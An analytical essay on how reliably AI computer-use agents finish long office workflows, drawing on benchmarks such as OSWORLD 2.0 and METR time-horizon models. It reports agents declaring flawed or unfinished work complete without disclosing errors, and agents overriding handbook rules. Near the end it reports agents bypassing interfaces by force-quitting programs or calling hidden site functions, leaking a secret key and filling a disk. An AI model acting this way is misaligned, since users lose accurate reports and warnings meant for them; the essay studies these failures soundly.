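OSWorld uses mostly free software on Linux, but many offices use Microsoft's programs. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, which covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Each task comes with a short brief and the files to edit. The agent sees the documents only as screenshots and works by clicking and typing. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

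GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. This is an average partial score, so an agent could get 98% by making a small mistake in every task or larger mistakes in a few. Opus 5.5 lost points on only two of the 52 tasks, both of which required following a drawn line. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models.

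The strongest agents no longer had difficulty operating the browser. Five models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Most lost points came from misreading the screen, which accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's losses among the seven that Artificial Analysis examined closely.

The agents rarely told the user about these mistakes. Their instructions were to finish once they believed the work was complete. Across the models, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Trying again often didn't help. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt.

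A single misread number can make a tax return wrong while barely lowering an agent's score. Suppose an agent enters 200 receipts and reads $1,849 as $1,349 on one of them. With partial credit, it would score 99.5% on the receipts, but the total would be $500 too low, and the taxpayer would get a message that the return was ready. A general manager might make the same mistake, but would be more likely to notice that the total didn't match the bank statement.

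The top models scored two to three points higher, at a half to a third of the cost, when Artificial Analysis gave them code tools instead of a browser. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. An agent doing a firm's accounts should therefore download the firm's bank records as a data file where the bank allows it. It would still need the screen for scanned receipts and for websites with no download button.

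The word "solved" in the title is fair for tasks like these, which state what to do and supply the files. They don't require the agent to write to a supplier for a missing invoice or decide whether a laptop was a business expense.

### Does the software trend carry over to computer use?

Forecasters who apply METR's software trend to office work assume that agents improve similarly at computer use. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested this with published results from nine benchmarks in software, science, mathematics, computer use and other fields. In software and reasoning, the best models had 50% time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, at roughly a minute or two. They were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind those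 in software and reasoning.

Similar growth was not inevitable. By METR's estimate, the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

The OSWorld estimate rests on very little data. METR normally fits its curve to a model's results on individual tasks, but here it had only one overall score for each model. It therefore assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does for software, and searched for the horizon $h$ that would produce the published score $s$:

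$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.6(\log_2 h-\log_2 t_i)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $t_i$ is the time task $i$ takes a person. The slope of 0.6 means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR took the human times from the original OSWorld study and lengthened them by 38% to allow for the 28% of attempts in which people failed.

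When METR tried this shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were usually within 25% of those from the full method. It warned that the errors could be much larger when the horizon is far from the median task length. It also said its uncertainty about OSWorld was high. It had almost no other examples of fields with such short horizons, and could not tell whether such fields would catch up or stall.

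METR does not seem to have published a newer figure for computer use, but the newer OSWorld scores allow a rough update. The table below uses METR's formula and assumes every OSWorld task takes two minutes. The second row also assumes that a tenth of the tasks are impossible to pass, which is one way to account for the faulty tasks that Epoch AI found.

| Assumption | Horizon in July 2025 (score 43.9%) | Horizon in August 2026 (score 86.0%) | Doubling time |
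|---|---|---|---|
| Every task can be passed | 1.5 minutes | 16 minutes | 3.5 months |
| A tenth cannot be passed | 1.9 minutes | 69 minutes | 2.3 months |

On either assumption, computer-use horizons have grown at least as fast as the software horizons METR measured in November 2026, which doubled about every 3.6 months. The current computer-use horizon is much less certain than its growth rate, because changing one assumption about faulty tasks more than quadruples the estimate. Both estimates for 2026 are far above the two minutes that a typical OSWorld task takes and far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks in February. OSWorld has too few long tasks to show how much of the gap between computer use and software is real.

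The recent growth may also include a one-time gain from better clicking. METR suggested that computer use lagged partly because agents clicked inaccurately, citing the original OSWorld study, in which more than 75% of 550 sampled failures involved inaccurate clicks. Poor clicking can ruin even a very short task, so fixing it would raise scores quickly. The Artificial Analysis test shows that the best agents have now largely fixed it. Further progress depends more on reading accurately, planning and checking the result, which may not improve at the same pace.

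Computer use has improved faster than some arguments from 2025 suggest. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* used OSWorld to show that time horizons can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. At the time, the best AI systems completed only a little over 40% of OSWorld's short tasks, even though they could already do some software tasks that take people much longer. The general argument still holds, but the OSWorld example is out of date.

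Agents are typically faster than people on METR's software tasks, but an earlier study that *cua-speedrun* cites found them slower than people on OSWorld. They have probably become faster since. In the Artificial Analysis test, GPT-6 Astra took about a minute and a half per task to generate its output, not counting the time spent waiting for pages to load.

Since June 2026, the OSWorld project page has directed researchers to the much longer tasks of *OSWORLD 2.0*.

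## How errors accumulate over a long task

An agent can be very good at single steps and still seldom finish a long job. Suppose a job takes 318 steps, roughly ten times as many as agents take on an OSWorld task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before it, and one failed step ruins the job, the chance of getting through all $n$ steps is

$$P = p^n$$

If the agent gets 99% of steps right, it finishes about 4% of such jobs. To have an even chance of finishing, it must get about 99.78% right, or make one error in roughly 460 steps. For a 90% chance, it needs about 99.97%, or one error in roughly 3,000 steps.

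Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula round to find how many steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to some level $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. The move from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, yet it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. This is a good reason to expect small gains on short computer tasks to bring large gains on long ones. But such small gains are hard to measure, and OSWorld can't measure them because about a tenth of its tasks are faulty.

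### A constant failure rate

Office work doesn't come divided into equal steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, avoided this problem by counting the minutes a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each of those minutes. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

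where $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Success halves with every additional stretch of length $h$, just as half of a radioactive substance decays in each half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work by repeating itself.

The model also gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$ as $t_p = h \ln p / \ln 0.5$. The table below applies this formula to the 27-hour horizon that METR reported for software tasks in November 2026, and to a job that takes a person 40 hours, which is one way to read Patel's "week".

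| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 27 hours | 50% horizon needed for a 40-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours | 124 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours | 263 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 23 minutes | 2,760 hours |

On this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would finish the 40-hour job 36% of the time. An agent would need a 50% horizon of more than a working year to finish the job 99% of the time. Ord estimated that, at the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

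The required success rate depends on the job. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) observed that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, because failures are costly and hard to spot. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, an agent's 98% horizon is about 1/34 of its 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has a 98% horizon of about 47 minutes.

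Ord found that his curve fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It slightly overestimated the length of tasks that models can complete at high success rates. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a ratio of roughly a fifth for models in general. For Claude Opus 4.6, a year later, METR's curve gave a ratio of only about a tenth.

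### Why 99% horizons are so uncertain

Curves that give roughly the same horizon at 50% success can give very different horizons at 99%. Three of them give the following horizons for Claude Opus 4.6. The 99% figures come from extending each formula.

| Curve | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Logistic curve with the same slope for every model | about 8 hours | about 1.6 hours | 2 minutes |
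| Constant failure rate, starting from 12 hours | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |

The highest estimate is about 1.4 times the lowest at 50%, but more than 30 times at 99%. The 19-second estimate shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on a slope that a few failures on very easy tasks can distort. When METR compared different curves, the one with a shared slope best predicted results on unseen tasks.

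Better curves won't help much without more data. METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is more than the 228 in its entire January set. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

The published 80% horizons have a milder form of this problem. METR's curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, so an agent's 80% horizon may fall when the agent improves on tasks it passes 20% of the time.

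### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

Ord's model assumes that an agent is as likely to fail in the last hour as in the first. To test this, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive. It can be written as

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. Below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest. With $\kappa$ at 0.6, an agent succeeds less often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and more often on long ones. It succeeds 84% of the time instead of 93% on a task a tenth as long as its horizon, and 20% instead of 6% on a task four times as long as its horizon.

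Ord accepted this result in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. He also noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at about a twentieth of what a logistic curve gives. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models, so the data don't favour either one. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

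People had an even lower $\kappa$, about 0.37. In METR's original data, human success fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, it would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Hamilton suggests that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. Or people may be better at correcting their mistakes. But the human data combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

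Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote that differences between tasks could do the same for AI agents. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent would complete 41% of all four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate for all tasks would predict 17% at eight hours, the square of 41%, but the agent would complete 29%. It would do better than predicted without becoming more careful, because it would fail nearly all the hard tasks and its successes at that length would be almost entirely on easy ones.

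Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any logistic curve like METR's with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or even a rising one. The slope for Opus 4.6 is about 0.6, so Hamilton's results can't show that agents fail less often as a task goes on.

If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent that repeats a task should usually pass every attempt or fail every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all passes or all failures. Their baseline model, which treats every attempt as independent, predicted about 60%.

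Zhao used this agreement to separate differences between tasks from changes within a task, and found no evidence of a falling failure rate. Some of the strongest models showed signs of a rising one. In METR's older data, all five strong models showed these signs when Zhao compared attempts made at different times. In the newer data, three out of five did, but none did when Zhao used only the newer tasks that METR had timed with real people.

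Even this analysis relies on the first hour of a ten-hour task being as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next step. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of 24 steps, and 48-step chains that began with the same 24 steps, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version but only 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when its chains went from 48 steps to 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Both are small open models and neither was using a computer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading agents.

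A forecaster who wants to know how often an agent will succeed on a random 40-hour task can use the flatter curve without knowing its cause. The cause matters more for one particular job. If the curve is flatter because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an agent's chance of finishing Patel's taxes depends heavily on whether they are easy or hard for their length, and may be far from the average for 40-hour tasks.

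### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether early errors make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and almost all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so a constant error rate couldn't explain the result.

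To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers put in, the more errors the models made afterwards. Making the models larger didn't fix this, probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

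Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were wrong or correct. Reasoning also allowed models to do far more additions in a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error every 10,000 steps. Today's leading agents also reason before acting, so their past errors are probably less of a problem than the results for non-reasoning models suggest.

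But mistakes also remain in the files. An agent that starts by importing the wrong year's bank records can categorise every payment correctly and still produce a useless return. The results of OSWorld-Pro, which has about nine subgoals per task, show signs of such damage. If Claude Opus 4.8 had missed subgoals independently of one another, it would have finished only 28% of the tasks, but it finished 77.7%. In the tasks it failed, it missed more than five of the nine subgoals on average, while an agent that failed at a random point and lost everything after it would miss five.

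In the tasks it failed, GPT-5.6 Sol missed only about two and a half subgoals on average, so it often went on to complete later parts of the work. These averages are rough because the number of subgoals varies between tasks, but they suggest that the simple formula can greatly underestimate the chance of full completion when errors cluster.

### Catching and repairing mistakes

The formula also leaves out repair. An agent that clicks the wrong button can notice and go back, and one that misreads an invoice can find the error when the totals don't match. Suppose an agent makes an error on a fraction $e$ of its steps, and catches and repairs a fraction $r$ of those errors before they do any damage. Its chance of finishing $n$ steps is then

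$$P = \left(1 - e(1-r)\right)^n$$

For the 318-step job, with an error on 1% of steps:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 97% | 91% |

An agent that catches and corrects nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. Better error correction could therefore make long jobs feasible quickly, even if agents keep making mistakes at about the same rate. Checking takes extra steps, but for most office work that is a much smaller problem than a failed job.

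A constant failure rate fit the data well, which Ord took as a sign that agents in early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. That was only an inference from the shape of the curve, and Zhao's results weaken it. The office test by Artificial Analysis gives more direct evidence. Agents rarely mentioned the mistakes left in their finished work, so they had probably missed most of them. The test doesn't measure how many errors they repaired, because a repaired error doesn't lower the score.

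Telling a model to check its answers may not be enough. When Sinha and colleagues tried this with models that didn't reason before answering, it only partly removed the effect of earlier mistakes. Removing the earlier history from the model's context worked better. Zhao got a similar benefit by restarting the arithmetic halfway through from the correct intermediate value, which lowered the error rate on the second half to that of a short task.

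A business owner could do something similar with the taxes by having the agent reconcile each month with the bank statement before starting the next. But the restart only helps if the intermediate result is correct, so someone or something has to verify it. An agent can also go back and correct a spreadsheet entry, but some steps can't be undone, such as sending an email that asks a customer to pay the wrong amount.

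### Solving the same task every time

Two agents with the same 80% success rate can differ in how consistently they solve a given task. Suppose agent A always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, while agent B has an 80% chance on every attempt at every task. They would score about the same on a test that runs each task once. If each task were run ten times, A would solve 80% of the tasks all ten times, but B would do so for only about 11%.

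Researchers measure this with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at the same task. Zhao traces it to tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents use tools while dealing with a user. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and succeeds on $c$ of them, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds on eight attempts out of ten gets 62% for two attempts and 22% for five. The similar-looking score pass@k measures something else, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. It suits work in which someone can easily recognise a correct result and discard the rest.

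Computer-use agents can solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested Agent S3, a computer-use system running on GPT-5, ten times on each task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so its results varied between attempts on about 42% of them. The paper attributes such inconsistency to chance events during a run, unclear instructions, and variation in the agent's approach.

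Software agents in METR's data were more consistent across repeated attempts than they would be if the attempts were independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant, that length would be four times shorter.

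Progress in consistency may also be slower than progress in average scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds on a fraction $\hat{p}$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. Agent A would score 1 and agent B about 0.36. An agent that always failed would also score 1, since it would be perfectly predictable.

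Across 15 models released over two years, overall reliability on two benchmarks improved only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. The overall reliability score includes consistent success, but also how well agents cope with reworded instructions and faulty tools, whether their stated confidence matches their results, and whether they take a similar route at a similar cost each time. A bank may need an auditable, repeatable route, while a podcaster who wants a correct tax return has less reason to mind if the agent opens the invoices in a different order.

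Both studies appeared in the first half of 2026, before the current leading models. In the more recent Artificial Analysis test, some models lost many of their points on the same items every time. Comparing several runs of such an agent would expose some of its errors, but the runs would also agree on some wrong answers. A business owner could learn more by having the agent redo last year's taxes several times, because an accountant has already worked out the right result. If the agent made the same mistakes each time, the owner would know which parts of this year's return to check, but if the mistakes varied, the owner would have to check everything.

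## Tests built from complete computer workflows

*OSWORLD 2.0*, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, measures how often an agent finishes long jobs, rather than estimating it with a failure-rate formula. Its 108 workflows have a median length of about 1.6 hours.

About 90% of the workflows came from a small group of annotators trained by the lab. They learned each field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself, then wrote the tasks, collected the files and programmed the scoring. Only a small share came from interviews with professionals in these fields, so most of the tasks reflect office work as careful outsiders understand it. Mengqi Yuan, one of the project's leaders, said in a September 2026 talk on *OSWORLD 2.0* that the benchmark also leaves out the specialist software of medicine, law and finance.

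The lab built its own copies of 31 websites so it can reset them before each run and inspect what the agent changed. They include portals for tax forms, brokerage statements and property-tax documents, the kind of sites Patel's agent would have to search for paperwork. In ten tasks, a new email or chat message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it has to do. In six, the agent has to notice that something is missing or wrong and ask the user. An AI model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts about the task.

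After each run, the lab's programs compare the final state of the computer with about 27 checkpoints, and AI judges decide about 12% of the points. The checkpoints have different weights. Yuan explained that entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, while handling the information the whole task depends on earns much more. Because only the final state counts, an agent can get an early step wrong and still earn points for later ones.

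### An expense claim in 493 steps

In the expense-claim task, the user has attended the NeurIPS 2025 conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the money back for registration, flights and hotels. One recorded run went as follows:

1. By step 9, the agent had read the travel guidelines, which give an account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
2. From step 10, it searched the inbox for receipts. One, for four nights at an Airbnb in Menlo Park, listed $1,846.00 for the room, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes. The agent needed the total, $2,353.99.
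3. At step 139, it opened an old expense report to find the employee number and cost centre.
4. At step 249, it filtered the bank transactions by travel and matched two flights and two Airbnb stays to their receipts.
5. At step 274, it ran a short program that assembled the evidence into three documents.
6. From step 290, it filled in the claim, with five lines of expenses, attached the documents and chose an approver. It submitted the claim at step 492.

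The run scored 76%. The agent had entered a wrong location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. If only full completion counts as success, the run failed, which seems right, since an accounts department would probably send the claim back. But the agent had done most of the work, and an employee who knew about the two problems could have fixed them in minutes.

### What the first models completed

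XLANG Lab tested each model at its highest reasoning setting, with a limit of 500 steps. The last column of the table shows the cost of an attempt divided by the share of tasks completed.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |
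| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

A person paid $351 for a task of median length would earn about $220 an hour. The real cost of using Opus 4.8 would have been higher, because someone would have to check every result to find the one in five that was right. MiniMax M3's low cost is based on only five completed tasks, presumably among the easiest.

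On the OSWORLD 2.0 tasks it failed, Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43% of the points, so its typical failure was less than half done. Runs like the expense claim, with one or two small mistakes, were better than the average failure. These scores don't really support the description of the remaining difficulty in *OSWORLD 2.0* as a "last mile", which is based on strong agents earning roughly half of the points but seldom finishing.

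Larger step budgets helped only up to a point. On the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, rose from 4.6% with 150 steps to 13.0% with 300, but only to 13.9% with 500.

### Longer tasks and the constant failure rate

The lab also published results by task length for four of the models. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. None of the four completed any of the 17 tasks that take longer than 163 minutes.

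These results can be used to test the assumption of a constant failure rate on computer use. If every task in the shortest group takes the full 45 minutes, which is a generous assumption, GPT-5.5's 24% success rate there would mean that its chance of success halves about every 22 minutes. The third column below shows how many tasks it should have completed at that rate, using the midpoint of each longer group's time range. The fourth column assumes instead that the agent cannot complete 70% of tasks, whatever their length, and that its chance of success on the other 30% halves every 90 minutes.

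| Human time (number of tasks) | GPT-5.5 completed | Constant failure rate | 30% within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes (25) | 6 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 45–90 minutes (21) | 4 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 90–137 minutes (24) | 4 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 137–163 minutes (21) | 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 163–360 minutes (17) | 0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

A constant failure rate alone predicts that success falls far too steeply as tasks get longer. It predicts that GPT-5.5 would complete about one task longer than an hour and a half, but GPT-5.5 completed about five. The version with 30% of tasks within reach fits much better. Because there are so few successes, other percentages would fit nearly as well, but any good fit has to start with a success rate far below 100%.

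Agents fail on most of these workflows, including the short ones, for reasons other than length. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, with an average score above 70%, while 44% were hard, with an average below 30%. In one booking task, the agent has to close an advertisement that drifts across the screen. People do this easily, but the agent works from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time it clicks. A faster agent, or one that could watch the screen continuously, might pass such tasks without becoming more reliable in general. Scores on workflows could therefore rise in jumps as developers remove particular obstacles.

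The task lengths in this analysis are rough, because two annotators per task chose ranges such as 10 to 30 minutes and the lab averaged the midpoints. The zero success rate on the 17 longest tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks, since an agent with a 16% chance of completing each one would still fail all of them about one time in twenty.

### What the later scores mean

Scores rose quickly after the launch. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, August 2026) reported "success" rates of 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 70.57% for Claude Opus 5 and 73% for Sai, an agent from Simular. Cross took the last figure to mean Sai could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human help.

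That is almost certainly a misreading of partial scores. The following entries come from the official *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard as it stood on 5 December 2026:

| Model and reasoning effort | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 33.3% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum (second entry) | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 27.3% | 62.7% |
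| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, adaptive | 26.9% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum (at launch) | 20.6% | 54.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's reported 62.57% is almost identical to its partial score here and more than twice its full-completion rate. Opus 5's reported 70.57% also falls within the range of its partial scores. Sai isn't on the leaderboard, but a model can have a 73% partial score and still leave most tasks unfinished. Opus 5 at extra-high effort earned 73.1% of the points and finished a third of the tasks.

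The harnesses differed too. All entries in the table use a setting that lets the model request several actions at once, while Sai is Simular's own agent system. Cross attributes the other two figures to OpenAI and Anthropic without describing their harnesses. Even on the leaderboard, Opus 5 has two entries at every effort level, with no explanation. At maximum effort, their full completion scores differ by 13 points, probably too much for chance alone.

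The best entry has more than doubled the launch score for full completion, and the gain reflects more than small final fixes. On the tasks it failed, Opus 5 earned about 60% of the points, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8. The leaderboard doesn't break these results down by task length, so the newer models may still fail nearly all of the longest workflows. It also has no human score, so it's unclear how often a careful person would satisfy all 27 checkpoints.

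The *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, hosted by Snorkel AI, does not include the newest models. At the time of Yuan's talk, Claude Fable 5.1 had just passed 45% full completion, although Anthropic reported that safeguards had intervened on some tasks and reduced their scores to zero. For the current leaders, the closest comparison is Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional workflows. Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the latest version of that test. Only about a third of its public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so these scores measure professional work in general more than the ability to use a graphical interface.

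### The same subtask, alone and inside a project

Three-hour tasks may involve less familiar software or finer judgments than 30-minute tasks, so agents could do worse on them even if their performance didn't decline over time. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) separated these differences from the effect of length by testing agents on the same subtasks both alone and as part of a complete project, with identical scoring criteria. The agents did substantially worse inside the projects. Since the subtasks and scoring were the same, the difference must come from the rest of the project.

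The benchmark, published in December 2026, contains 32 everyday projects collected from people with different backgrounds. They take place in a simulated world with 70 web applications. A project can take thousands of steps, and later stages use the decisions, calculations and files from earlier ones. Projects have an average of 195 scoring criteria. The strongest model completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, but no model completed a whole project with any harness.

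Zero out of 32 is about what you would expect from these subtask scores, so it need not indicate a hard barrier. If a project had five subtasks, and an agent had an independent 38.5% chance on each, it would finish fewer than one project in a hundred. The project score could stay at zero for some time while subtask scores improve modestly, and then it might rise quickly.

Chua's comparison combines two ways a long project can cause failures. An agent may start a subtask with a wrong figure from an earlier stage, or it may perform worse because its memory is full of earlier steps. Reconciling the accounts each month would catch the wrong figure but wouldn't clear the memory.

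The projects in HandsOffBench, like the workflows in OSWORLD 2.0, are long because their parts depend on one another. Bookkeeping also involves a lot of repetition, and OS-Marathon, another 2026 benchmark, focuses on long repetitive tasks. Repetition makes it easy to lose count. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a set of 300 workflows on computers, phones and the web, one agent made five confirmed travel bookings but booked one item twice and left another out. A different agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. In OSWORLD 2.0, however, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about as well on the 43 tasks that require keeping track of many similar items as they did overall. In bookkeeping, the number of receipts may therefore be a smaller obstacle than the exceptions among them.

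*OS-Omni* also found large differences between operating systems. All three leading models it tested beat people on Linux workflows, but the best result was 25.6 percentage points below the human score on Macs and 33.5 points below on iPhone software. Scores on OSWORLD 2.0, which runs on Linux, may overstate how well models would perform at a firm that works on Macs.

### How the agents fail

Few failures on these workflows come from clicking errors. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 labelled the problems in 108 runs by each of several models, including itself, and people checked the labels. A run could have more than one label.

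| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Final result didn't match the exact requirements | 85% | 84% |
| Stopped too early or reported unfinished work as done | 83% | 80% |
| Repeated attempts without progress | 56% | 91% |
| Drifted from the instructions or the plan | 48% | 54% |
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 20% | 46% |
| Ran short of steps or time | 1% | 24% |
| Possible fault in the test or its scoring | 43% | 40% |

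The bottom row shows that about two fifths of the runs were labeled as having a possible mismatch between what the agent had done and what the test recorded, for example because a session had expired. These mismatches are plausible but have not been confirmed. With 27 checkpoints per task, one faulty checkpoint is enough to turn a correct result into a failure. This may explain some of the gap between partial score and full completion.

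Agents often lose track of requirements they have read. Yuan described an agent that reads a number near the beginning of a task and has forgotten it by step 300. This explains why agents can pass the hardest checkpoint in a task and fail a simple one. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) tested the same weakness with 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 model configurations satisfied every criterion in 36.2% of attempts, and most of the leading ones did so in less than 25%. Some agents ran a check the handbook required and then acted against its result. Others followed a plausible request from someone in the simulated company even though the handbook forbade it. A bookkeeping agent would face the same kind of request if an employee asked it to file a private dinner as a client meeting.

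Agents also miss changes that arrive while they work. In one purchase-order task, a manager posts budget rules and approved suppliers in a chat. While the agent works, further messages make an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and change a supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval for one purchase. Missed updates are probably not the main reason for low scores, because each model completed three of the ten tasks in which messages arrive midway, a higher share than it completed overall.

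When information is missing, weaker agents tend to carry on without it. One visa task requires proof of $18,000, but the bank certificate on file shows only $12,000. Some agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 asked the user for a new certificate, checked it and then submitted the application. It lost points only because of a fault in the scoring. Only six tasks require the agent to ask a question, so it is hard to say how often today's agents would ask when they should.

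Most agents rarely look for their own mistakes, so they can't repair a large share of them. Recovering from errors and repairing earlier work took up less than 7% of the activity of every model XLANG Lab analysed.

Agents can also do damage that the completion score doesn't measure. One published a project on a public code site with a secret access key in it. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio to a disk with 398 megabytes free and filled it. When the ordinary way of doing something in a program was blocked, agents often forced a workaround. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in a third of their runs, for instance by force-quitting a program or calling a website's hidden functions. On a tax portal, this could skip a warning that a person was supposed to read.

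### What better harnesses recover

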